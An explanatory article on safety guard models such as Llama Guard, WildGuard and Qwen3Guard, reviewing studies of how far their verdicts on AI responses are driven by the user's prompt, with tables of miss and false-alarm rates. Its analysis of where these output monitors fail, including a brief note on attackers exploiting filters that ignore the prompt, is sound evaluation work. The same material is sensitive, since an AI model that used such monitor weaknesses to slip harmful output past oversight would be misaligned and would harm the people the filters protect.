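# Do safety moderators judge the response or the prompt? How prompts, label order and context distort verdicts on model output

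## What is a safety moderator asked to decide about a response?

A safety moderator, or guard model, is a language model trained to label text in a conversation between a person and an AI model as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models as filters around the main model, and researchers use them to score experiments, for instance to count how often an attack gets a harmful answer out of a model. Well-known families include Meta's Llama Guard, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Most guard models are small by current standards. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion.

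A guard can label the person's prompt or the model's response. Tests since 2024 have found that many guards still produce verdicts that track the prompt when the task is to label the response. Whether that is an error depends on the exact task.

### Before the main model or after it

A guard can check the prompt before the main model sees it (input filtering) or the response before the person sees it (output filtering). Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the advantages of each. Input filtering stops an unsafe request before the main model writes anything. Output filtering gives the main model a chance to refuse a bad request or steer the person elsewhere, and withholds the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering cut safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

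*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) formally describes output filtering as a system that passes the response on if the guard labels it safe and otherwise returns a fixed refusal. This requires running a second model on every exchange.

The gain can be large. In *WildGuard*, Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) used their guard to filter both the prompts sent to an open chat model, Tulu-2-dpo-7B, and its responses. They tested it on 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). The attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of the benign prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. These figures are for both filters together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the response label.

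### One call to Llama Guard

Before 2023, developers who wanted a filter mostly had to use tools built for online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that none of these tools separated the risk in what a user writes from the risk in what an AI model writes, even though users generally ask for information and AI models generally supply it. Their guard has separate tasks for the two. Prompt classification decides whether the user's request is unsafe, and response classification decides whether the AI model's reply is. They wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to make this separation.

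A call to Llama Guard is one block of text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the following template for Llama Guard 4.

1. A task line tells the guard to check for unsafe content in "Agent" messages under a safety policy. For prompt classification the word is "User" instead.
2. A list of unsafe categories follows, from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse). The operator can add a description to each category or substitute a different list.
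3. The conversation comes next, with each message under its speaker's role.
4. A closing instruction requests an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" Agent message and fixes the form of the answer: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

The two tasks differ mainly in the role word. The weights and output words stay the same, and the category list can too. Inan and colleagues considered it convenient that a change of wording was enough to separate the tasks. The only other difference is what the conversation contains. Meta tells developers to leave the response out when the guard is to label the prompt, and to include both when it is to label the response, because the prompt then provides "important context". So whenever the guard labels a response, its input also includes the whole prompt, directly above the response, and only a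 few words of instruction specify which of the two to judge.

The instruction for response moderation in *FlexGuard* (2026) marks the user's text as "context only; not assessed". WildGuard takes the prompt and response together and outputs separate labels for a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful response. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the policy for inputs covers queries that raise potentially harmful topics or try to elicit an unsafe answer. The policy for outputs covers content that delivers harmful information or advice, so a topic alone can make a prompt unsafe but not a response.

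Trained guards do respond to the role, at least in part. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a test that gave four guards the same written cases twice, once in the user's slot and once in the assistant's, and measured how well their scores separated cases that broke a rule from cases that kept it. All four did better with the text in the assistant's slot. WildGuard gained the most, an average of 0.32 in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This is an unusual use for a chat filter, but it shows that the slot changes the score even when the words are identical.

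### From a verdict word to a probability

Like any language model, a guard writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The verdict token is the output word, such as "safe" or "unsafe", whose probability gives the guard's decision. To get a usable probability, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits *z* of the possible verdict tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale so that the verdicts sum to 1:

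$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 and the logit for "safe" is 1, the result is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. The result depends only on the gap between the two logits. The filter then compares it with a threshold, commonly 0.5. An operator who worries more about missing harmful content than about blocking harmless content can set a lower threshold.

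This rescaling returns a plausible probability even when a script reads the wrong token. WildGuard writes "Harmful request:" before its first verdict, so a script that reads the first generated token reads the label instead of the verdict. If the two verdict tokens hold only 0.3% and 0.1% of the total probability there, rescaling turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) therefore records the two tokens' combined probability before rescaling and treats any value not close to 1 as a format failure.

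A guard can also give a verdict without generating a word for it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an output guard that computes its two scores from the model's internal state at each token of the response. One pass gives a verdict on the response up to each token, which suits chatbots that display their answers as they write them.

In this notation, *y* stands for "safe" or "unsafe". Prompt classification estimates p(y | prompt), and response classification estimates p(y | prompt, response). In response classification, *y* is the label of the response alone. The guard's instruction specifies this, but Liu and colleagues, who treat the instruction as a further condition, omit it from their formulas for simplicity.

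### Four pairs and their correct labels

Inan and colleagues illustrate the two tasks, judging the prompt and judging the response, with a person who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it counts as criminal planning. Since prompts and responses can each be safe or unsafe, there are four possible combinations.

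| The prompt asks | The response | Prompt label | Correct response label |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to buy a tiger | explains the legal limits on owning one | safe | safe |
| how to buy a tiger | suggests stealing one from a zoo | safe | unsafe |
| how to steal a tiger from a zoo | declines to help | unsafe | safe |
| how to steal a tiger from a zoo | lays out a plan for the theft | unsafe | unsafe |

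A refusal of a harmful request is a safe response, however vile the request. One of WildGuard's training examples pairs a refusal with a request for a paragraph on the "inherent nature" of people from the Middle East, framed as a translation exercise. Its labels are "yes" for harmful request and "no" for harmful response. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026) applies a fixed rule that labels a response safe whenever it detects a refusal, regardless of the safety score. This rule depends on how accurately the guard detects refusals, since some replies open with a refusal and then comply. *HaloGuard 2.0* counts those replies as unsafe.

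It is also safe, though unhelpful, to refuse a harmless request, such as a request to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Han and colleagues gave refusal its own label partly because a harm label cannot distinguish a needless refusal from a good answer.

The mixed pairs in the middle rows also appear in training data. Meta's red team, the staff who probe its models for harmful behavior, labelled the prompt and the response separately in 13,997 pairs for the first Llama Guard. They labelled 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses unsafe, so at least 678 pairs had a safe prompt and an unsafe response.

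### Input-driven classification

Input-driven classification occurs when a guard's verdict on a response depends on the prompt in a way the response does not warrant. Suppose the same response is paired with two different prompts, and its correct label is the same in both cases. If the guard's probability of "unsafe" changes with the prompt, that change is input-driven. If the probability crosses the threshold, the verdict also changes, and so does what the user sees.

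A guard's verdict should sometimes change with the prompt, because guards are supposed to see the prompt and some responses make no sense without it (a bare "yes" could be agreeing to anything). The change is a fault when nothing in the response, read in context, justifies it. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, call this fault "prompt leakage". They say a guard that judges the response should give nearly identical verdicts when the same safe response follows a safe prompt and then an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard models leaned towards "unsafe" after an unsafe prompt, even when the response was blank.

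In the extreme case, a guard would copy the prompt's label onto the response, and an output filter built on it would act as a second input filter. The guard would get the first and last rows of the tiger table right, but it would block the polite refusal and let through the advice to rob a zoo.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is safe content that the guard labels unsafe, and a miss is unsafe content that it labels safe. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the guard's scores rank unsafe items above safe ones across all thresholds.

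Meta reports that Llama Guard 4, used as an output filter on English text, misses 31% of unsafe responses (a recall of 69%) and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones on an in-house test set. The balance between the two errors varies between guards, but *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guards, finds that Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard all miss unsafe content at a considerably higher rate than they flag safe content.

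A guard can have a high AUPRC and a low F1. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 90.9 out of 100 on SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with responses, but an F1 of only 26.2 at the 0.5 threshold. It ranked the responses well but most likely gave few of the unsafe ones a score above 0.5. Changing the threshold can't fix a poor ranking, but because this guard's ranking was good, a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost F1.

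None of these measures detects input-driven classification unless the test set contains enough mixed pairs. Suppose a test has 100 pairs: 45 with a safe prompt and a safe response, 45 with an unsafe prompt and an unsafe response, and 5 of each mixed kind. The guard that copies the prompt's label makes 5 false alarms and 5 misses, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90 without reading any responses. For comparison, the first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.884 for response classification on its own test set. For SafeRLHF, Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe response, then sampled 1,000 pairs, so the prompt alone reveals almost nothing about the right label.

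## What do guards say when the response is blank?

When a response is blank, only the prompt can sway the verdict. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues used this to test the first three versions of Llama Guard, in what seems to be the first demonstration of input-driven classification in guard models. They were mainly studying calibration, meaning how well a guard's stated probabilities match how often it is right, and ran the test to find out why those probabilities were unreliable.

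The test used 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest, WildGuard's own test set of 1,725 items, and replaced every response with a single space. Each guard ran in response classification, and its probability of "safe" was averaged separately for safe and unsafe prompts. A companion test also replaced the prompt with a space. The table gives the average probability of "safe" for the blank response, in percent.

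| Guard | Blank prompt | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Gap, safe minus unsafe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1 | 62.1 | 29.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2 | 63.0 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 62.9 | 16.4 | 46.5 |

The gap grows with each version, almost entirely because of the unsafe prompts. The average after safe prompts hardly differs between versions. Liu and colleagues concluded that the guards "act like conducting prompt classification even when response classification should be done".

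### Why the gap should be zero

If a guard's verdict depended only on the response, the guard would return the same probability all 200 times, because every response in the test is the same single space. The two averages would then be equal, whatever that probability was. Even a poor guard that gave every blank a 10% chance of being safe would have a gap of zero.

A guard needs the prompt to judge a bare "yes", because the prompt shows what the "yes" agrees to. A blank response contains no agreement, whether the person asked for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe, so the need for context doesn't justify different verdicts either.

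In the blank-prompt column, Llama Guard 2 and 3 rate an empty response as safe with about 99% confidence. Their average confidence falls only when there is a prompt, so these guards don't simply treat an empty response as unsafe.

### Nine guards on almost no text

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on the wholly blank exchange. Six of them can also label prompts, and these classified two further prompts, a single space and the word "unsafe" alone. The six include Llama Guard, WildGuard, and the defensive and permissive versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard. The other three, which only label responses, are MD-Judge, from Shanghai AI Lab, and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models. The figures are again probabilities of "safe", in percent.

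| Guard | Judging the prompt: a space | Judging the prompt: "unsafe" | Judging the response: both blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 98.8 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 91.7 |
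| MD-Judge | – | – | 89.3 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 77.7 |

The word "unsafe" shifted the first Llama Guard's score 57 points toward an unsafe verdict, and shifted the scores of Llama Guard 3 and the permissive Aegis-Guard by 37 points each. At a threshold of 0.5, it changed the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" only for the first Llama Guard and the permissive Aegis-Guard. The defensive Aegis-Guard already labelled a single space unsafe. Part of the effect could be repetition, because Llama Guard outputs the same word, "unsafe", as its verdict. The score changed least for WildGuard, which answers "yes" or "no" instead.

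This test used prompt classification, so it can't show which half of an exchange a guard judges. It shows how little text is enough to move some of these guards. The last column also shows that they have no common default for an empty exchange, since the probability of "safe" ranges from 29.4% to 99.2%. (The two Aegis guards have identical figures in the first and last columns, perhaps because the same text reached them both times.)

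### From averages to blocked responses

The gaps are differences between average probabilities, but an operator cares about how many responses the filter would block. If 100 blanks average 62.9%, they could all have scored 62.9% and passed, or 63 could have scored close to 100% and 37 close to zero, in which case the filter would block 37.

The averages after unsafe prompts show the minimum number of blanks each guard labelled unsafe. At the 0.5 threshold, a blank is labelled safe only if its probability of "safe" is at least 50%. Llama Guard 3's 100 probabilities average 16.4%, so at most 32 of them can be that high, and it must have labelled at least 68 blanks unsafe. The same calculation gives at least 57 for Llama Guard 2 and at least 42 for the first Llama Guard.

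The averages don't strictly prove that block rates differ between the two groups, because up to 74 of Llama Guard 3's blanks after safe prompts could also have fallen below the threshold, though only if many scores were just under 50%. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 made most of their predictions on ordinary inputs with over 90% confidence. If this also held for blanks, Llama Guard 3 would have blocked roughly 37% of them after safe prompts and 84% after unsafe ones.

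The gaps are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The published figures have no error bars, but with 100 probabilities in each group, the standard error of each gap can't be more than about 7 points, and the smallest gap is 33. The growth from version to version is less certain, because increases of 8 and 5 points could shrink or vanish with another sample of prompts.

### Were the guards really classifying the prompt?

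Liu and colleagues also published error rates for ordinary prompt classification on WildGuardTest, which allow a rough check of their conclusion. In that task Llama Guard 3 labelled 95.6% of the safe prompts and 34.9% of the unsafe ones "safe", a gap of 60.7 points. For Llama Guard 2 the gap was 52.8 points, and for the first version 36.7. The blank-response gaps rise in the same order and are about 77% to 90% as large. (The comparison is rough because it sets shares of verdicts on the whole test set beside average probabilities on a sample.)

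This suggests that the gap grew because later versions are better at recognizing unsafe prompts, which still affects the verdict when the response is blank. The larger gap does not necessarily mean that Llama Guard 3 uses the response less than its predecessors did.

The level of the scores fits the conclusion less well. When asked to judge the prompt, Llama Guard 3 flags only 4.4% of the safe prompts. If it had merely switched to judging the prompt, it would have passed nearly all the blank responses after safe prompts, but it gave them an average "unsafe" probability of 37.1%. In all three versions, a safe prompt with a blank response gets a much higher "unsafe" score than a safe prompt alone or a wholly blank exchange, possibly because the input is odd. The prompt accounts for the difference between the two groups but not for the whole score.

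The conclusion also doesn't fully apply to responses that contain text. WildGuardTest has 754 unsafe prompts but only 285 unsafe responses. If Llama Guard 3 had copied its prompt verdicts onto the responses, it would have flagged about 530 of them, including at least 17% of the safe ones. It actually flagged 3.5% of the safe ones. The prompt still has a milder influence, since Lek and colleagues measured a shift of 20.6 points for the same guard with real safe responses, less than half the gap with blank ones.

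### Is a blank a fair test?

Guards are trained overwhelmingly on responses with words in them, and a model's output on unfamiliar input such as a blank can be a poor guide to its normal behavior. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that using content-free text to measure a guard's bias "may not always be accurate enough". A guard may also process the space as missing text rather than as an empty reply, leaving it only the prompt to predict from.

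I think this is the most serious objection, but it affects only how we interpret the size of the gap, not whether the gap exists. The 46.5-point gap on blank responses is not an estimate of the gap on normal traffic. Near-empty responses do occur in practice, though, because a filter that scores a response while the main model is writing it has almost nothing but the prompt to work with at the first few tokens.

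One could also dispute which label is right for a blank response. Liu and colleagues say it should "logically" count as safe, and several published definitions support them. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tools that score harmful output, counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the prompt and useful for its goal. It also reproduces the judge's rules from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, which require an "unsafe" response to supply specific details. A blank response is safe under both. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) gives its judge a third label, "invalid", for any response that does not form a natural sentence, which would presumably include a blank one.

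The gap remains whichever of these rules is right. Each rule gives a blank the same label after a safe prompt as after an unsafe one, so the choice of label can't produce a difference between the groups. A different rule could treat silence as harmful after certain prompts, such as a message from someone about to attempt suicide, but those prompts would have to make up a large part of the unsafe sample to explain gaps of this size.

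Liu and colleagues list WildGuard and Aegis-Guard among the guards that can label both prompts and responses, but they ran the test with safe and unsafe prompts only on Llama Guard. These three results come from one company's models, with closely related instructions, so they can't establish that guards in general behave this way.

### Later tests with little or no response

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication on guards from 2025 and 2026. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It collected responses from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts, fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then withheld the response at test time. Of the 6,998 test pairs, 3.56% had a harmful response.

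The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.885 with the response and 0.052 without it, barely above the 0.036 expected from random scores. Without the response, it flagged almost every pair at the threshold chosen for full responses, although about 42% of the test prompts were benign. This failure differs from the one in the 2024 experiment, where safe and unsafe prompts led to very different scores. Retraining can evidently change how a guard behaves without a response.

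WildGuard behaved differently after the same kind of fine-tuning, with an AUPRC of 0.379 from the prompt alone and 0.685 with the response. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies more on the response because Meta built it to label both prompts and responses. This can't be the full explanation, since WildGuard's developers also built it to do both.

The results before fine-tuning look more like prompt classification. Based on the published precision and recall, the original Llama Guard 3 flagged about half of the pairs when the response was withheld and about 9% when it was present. WildGuard flagged about half and 5%. Mishra and colleagues don't report separate scores for safe and unsafe prompts, so their results provide no gap to compare with the 2024 results.

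Yang and colleagues tested nearly empty replies, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. The JailbreakBench rules explicitly class such replies as safe, but GPT-4o, judging under those rules, gave them an average harmfulness of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guard models also had trouble. On a measure where 1 means that every harmful response outscores the harmless one, ShieldGemma got 1.000 when the harmless reply was a refusal and 0.100 when it was an empty affirmation, even though a tie with an affirmation counted for half a point and a tie with a refusal for nothing. Llama Guard 4 got 0.533 with refusals and 0.331 with affirmations, partly because it missed some harmful responses. The test can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the promise of help, because every prompt in the benchmark is harmful and every affirmation promises help.

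## Does the prompt still sway the verdict when the response has content?

The prompt still shifts most guards' verdicts when the response has real text, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. It should matter less than it did with a blank response, because the guard now has something to judge. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. One put the same response after two different prompts, and the other hid the prompt from the guard.

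### The same response after two prompts

In a matched-pair test, Lek and colleagues attached each of 250 safe responses once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, and had eight guards classify the response both times.

The table shows how far, in percentage points, each guard moved towards "unsafe" when the prompt became unsafe. The last column gives the rise in "unsafe" verdicts as a number of responses.

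| Guard | Rise in average probability of "unsafe" | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts | Extra responses flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 38.6 | 42.4 | 106 |
| WildGuard | 29.2 | 30.8 | 77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 52 |
| Granite Guardian | 12.2 | 14.0 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.8 | 13.2 | 33 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 9.9 | 6.0 | 15 |
| NemoGuard | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 |

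Granite Guardian comes from IBM and NemoGuard from NVIDIA. Lek and colleagues built their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text of the response.

The published figures show only the increases, not the starting levels. But every response in the test is safe, so every "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm, and Qwen3Guard must have raised at least 106 after the unsafe prompts. It ran in "strict" mode, which counts its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, and its verdicts might have shifted less in a looser mode. Safe responses to unsafe prompts are common. Mishra and colleagues found that at least 93% of the responses seven models gave to malicious prompts were safe.

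Most of the changed verdicts don't look borderline. Qwen3Guard's average "unsafe" probability rose almost as much as its share of "unsafe" verdicts, which would happen if the responses that changed label jumped from near 0 to near 1. By contrast, LLaDA-Guard's average score rose by 9.9 points but its share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by only 6, so lowering its threshold might produce more prompt-driven false alarms.

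The paper's main text differs slightly from its table. The text puts WildGuard "and several other" guards at approximately 30%, but in the table only Qwen3Guard and WildGuard reach that level, and the next guard is at 20.8%. The text also says LLaDA-Guard has the lowest prompt leakage, although NemoGuard and ShieldGemma both score lower. Lek and colleagues set those two apart because both guards use separate templates for prompt and response classification.

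The text also describes the 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard as the share of cases in which the decision changed, but the table reports the difference between two rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If 20 responses went from "safe" to "unsafe" and 5 went the other way, the rise would be 15 responses, or 6%, but 25 verdicts would have changed.

With 250 pairs, the margin of error for the first six guards is roughly 3 to 6 points either way, assuming few verdicts moved in the opposite direction. That is small enough to separate Qwen3Guard from Llama Guard 3, but not to rank Granite Guardian against Llama Guard 4, which differ by two responses.

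### Two guards with almost no shift

ShieldGemma's result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guard that labels almost everything safe has few verdicts to change. The smallest and largest ShieldGemma models both have a low F1 on SafeRLHF at the 0.5 threshold. Lek and colleagues don't specify which size they used for the matched pairs. If they used one of those two, its scores may have been too low for any prompt to raise them above the threshold.

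NemoGuard is the more convincing case because it does catch unsafe responses. It and WildGuard both had an F1 of 92.4 on SafeRLHF, but an unsafe prompt added 1 false alarm to NemoGuard's total and 77 to WildGuard's. So a guard can judge responses accurately without reacting much to the prompt.

On some datasets, a classifier can predict the label of a response better than chance from the prompt alone. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested simple classifiers built on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. These aren't guard models, but they show how much the prompt reveals about the response label. On BeaverTails, a widely used set of prompts with responses, classifiers that saw only the prompt scored between 0.68 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the test used only prompts that had both safe and unsafe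 responses.

### Could the new prompt make a safe response unsafe?

The matched-pair test assumes that a safe response stays safe when the prompt changes. Whether that holds depends on how Lek and colleagues built the pairs, but they do not say where the 250 responses came from or how they matched the prompts.

The response "Go early on a weekday, when there are fewest people about" is good advice for someone who wants to visit a zoo. If the prompt asks for help stealing a tiger from the zoo, the same response is advice on committing a crime, and a safety moderator would be right to change its verdict. A refusal is safe after either prompt. So is a long explanation of the laws on tiger ownership, though it wouldn't answer the request for help with the theft.

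Lek and colleagues write that the verdict in response moderation depends on whether the response complies with a harmful request or refuses it. Under that definition, swapping the prompt can change the correct label. If 5% of the pairs contained responses like the advice about weekdays, an ideal guard would show a rise of 5 points, and LLaDA-Guard's 6-point rise would be close to ideal.

If all eight guards were tested on the same pairs, real changes of meaning can't account for a spread from 0 to 42 points between them. NemoGuard's result also suggests that pairs with such changes were rare, unless it ignored the prompt where it should have used it. Its average probability moved by 1.9 points, so it evidently received the prompt in some form. Most of the shift in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard is therefore probably a fault, but the exact share is unknown.

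### Hiding the prompt from the guard

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) kept the responses with their original prompts and compared a guard's verdicts with and without the prompt. The benchmark covers English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Some of its prompt-response pairs are translations from existing English benchmarks. In the rest, GPT-4o responded to requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country, such as touching Buddhist monks without permission in Myanmar.

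Tasawong and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which they call the top-performing safeguard, although Qwen3Guard had a higher average AUPRC on response classification alone (81.6 against 77.7). Qwen3Guard would have been a useful second subject, given its result on the matched pairs. Llama Guard 3 labelled the prompt and the response of each pair, and the researchers sorted the results by the combination of labels. They then repeated the response classification with the prompt hidden, but still showed the guard the prompt when it had to label the prompt itself.

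The table lists the combinations that they discuss. They quote a figure for the hidden-prompt run for two of them.

| Correct labels (prompt / response) | Guard's labels | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe / safe | safe / safe | 87% | – |
| safe / harmful | any wrong combination | over 99% | – |
| harmful / safe | safe / safe | 41% | – |
| harmful / safe | harmful / harmful | 4% | 1% |
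| harmful / harmful | safe / safe | 25% | – |
| harmful / harmful | safe / harmful | 4% | – |
| harmful / harmful | harmful / safe | 16% | 26% |

Some of these errors concern only the prompt. In 41% of the pairs with a harmful prompt and a safe response, the guard labeled both safe, so it misjudged the prompt but judged the response correctly. When both were harmful, it labeled both safe in 25% of cases and only the response safe in another 16%. It therefore missed 41% of these harmful responses, even though it could see the prompt.

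Hiding the prompt reduced one kind of false alarm from 4% to 1% but raised one kind of miss from 16% to 26%. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts introduce "shortcut reasoning", in which the guard flags the response because of the prompt. They found no significant bias from safe prompts, which made little difference to the verdicts.

The fall in false alarms fits this conclusion, since a safe response gives the guard no good reason to flag it. The rise in misses is harder to interpret. The guard may have been catching those responses only because the prompt was harmful, or it may have needed the prompt to understand them. Tasawong and colleagues argue against the second explanation because their pairs are single requests, where the harm is usually evident from the response alone. The exceptions could still account for some of the 10 points. The change in format could too,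 because Meta tells developers to include the prompt and Llama Guard 3 may do worse on any input that lacks it.

If 93 of every 100 responses to malicious prompts are safe and 7 are harmful, as in Mishra and colleagues' data, hiding the prompt would prevent about 3 false alarms and add less than 1 miss per 100 responses. This estimate is rough because it applies rates from one dataset to another. For an operator, one missed harmful response can also do more damage than three needless blocks.

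On this benchmark, Llama Guard 3's F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the standard 0.5. At 0.5 the guard flags relatively little, which limits how many false alarms a harmful prompt can cause. The 4% could be considerably higher at around 0.1.

Tasawong and colleagues ran the same analysis on Gemma-3-it 27B, a general chat model they instructed to act as a guard. They describe its errors as over-defensive, the opposite of Llama Guard 3's. On the translated benchmarks, it flagged 46% of the safe English responses. The under-defensive pattern in the table is therefore specific to Llama Guard 3, and the size of the prompt's effect may be too.

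### Harmful responses after safe prompts

Llama Guard 3 got over 99% of the pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful response wrong, often labelling both halves safe. The data support a less dramatic explanation than the safe prompt causing the guard to miss the harmful response.

The benchmark has only 18 pairs that annotators plainly labelled as a safe prompt with a harmful response. Sixteen of them come from the translated set, where every pair appears in eight languages, so they are two distinct pairs in translation. With 18 pairs, a single correct answer would lower the error rate to 94%, so "over 99%" could only mean 100%.

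The analysis therefore probably included pairs with a third label, "sensitive", for content that might upset or conflict with some group without harming anyone. Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. By that rule, the benchmark has 866 pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful response, and in 830 of them both the prompt and the response are labelled sensitive. A guard trained to detect crimes, weapons and hate would pass many of these responses whatever the prompt was. The annotators also often disagreed about them. For responses in the cultural set, their agreement on the three labels was 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

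Hiding the prompts left Llama Guard 3's outputs largely the same, which supports the same conclusion. If safe prompts had been pulling the verdicts towards "safe", the guard should have flagged more of these responses without them. It apparently doesn't recognize the content as harmful with or without the prompt, so this looks more like a gap in what it counts as harmful than input-driven classification.

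Harmful responses to harmless prompts also occur outside this benchmark. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes a set of labelled conversations in which 32 harmful responses followed prompts with the lowest severity rating, zero. Based on the recall it reports, these were about 23% of the harmful responses in the set. A filter that reviewed only the responses to prompts rated above zero would miss all 32, as would a guard that copied the prompt's label onto the response.

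### Changing the prompt or removing it

Swapping the prompt while keeping the response fixed isolates the effect of the prompt's content. The guard receives a full conversation in its usual format both times, so a change in the verdict must come from the difference in what the prompts request. However, at least one of the two conversations is probably artificial, and the swap may change what the response means.

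Removing the prompt avoids artificial pairings and keeps the original labels. But it takes away useful context along with any misleading influence, and it gives the guard an unusual input. The comparison therefore measures the net effect of showing the prompt. If the prompt helps a guard as often as it misleads it, that effect could be close to zero even when the prompt misleads the guard often.

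Llama Guard 3 was in both tests. Its false alarms on safe responses rose 20.8 points when the prompt changed from safe to unsafe, and fell 3 points when the prompt was removed. The responses may explain part of the difference. A safe response to a harmful request is often a refusal or a warning, which the guard can recognize from its wording. A helpful response to a harmless request has no such wording, so it could look like compliance when it follows a harmful prompt.

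The guard's errors on prompts also matter, because a prompt it considers harmless is unlikely to make the response look dangerous. In the *SEA-SafeguardBench* pairs with a harmful prompt and a safe response, the guard labelled at least 41% of the prompts safe. It raised false alarms on 4% of all these pairs, and all of them came from the remaining pairs, which make up at most 59% of the total. The false alarm rate among those remaining pairs is therefore about 7% or more.

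Both tests give more evidence about false alarms than about misses. Lek and colleagues used only safe responses, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* has too few plainly harmful responses to safe prompts to measure an effect. A direct test would take responses whose text is clearly harmful on its own, pair each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and count how many the guard lets through after the safe prompt.

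## When does judging a response require the prompt?

A guard needs the prompt when the response is ambiguous without it. "Yes, that dose works" is sound advice if the person asked about the usual painkiller dose for an adult, but dangerous if they asked about giving the same pills to a toddler. A guard can judge step-by-step instructions for a burglary without seeing the prompt. The prompt also provides statistical evidence, because harmful responses follow some prompts far more often than others, but this evidence probably justifies a smaller shift in the verdict than several guards show.

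### Responses that look harmless alone

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of about 11,500 responses, mostly from Reddit, whose safety depends on the message they answer. Annotators first read each response without its context to check that it was safe by itself. "I think so" passes this check but is unsafe as an answer to a claim that all members of a race are violent.

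A classifier trained on this data had an F1 of 84.0 out of 100 when given the earlier message and 70.6 without it. The difference was largest for responses that offend the user (85.2 against 63.0). It was smallest for unqualified medical advice (94.5 against 90.9), probably because such advice is recognizable from its vocabulary. The earlier message would help less on ordinary traffic, since the dataset leaves out every response whose harm is visible in its own text.

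Continuations can be as ambiguous as short answers. One prompt in WildGuardMix, which contains WildGuard's training and test data, asks the model to finish a checklist for drugging someone at a party. The next item could be as ordinary as "Park near the back door", and a moderator would need the earlier items in the prompt to recognize its purpose.

Attackers can also exploit a filter that ignores the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the output alongside its input, and testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The evidence is weak because these rates are based on only 13 weaknesses before the change and 2 after, and the new classifier was also larger than the old output classifier.

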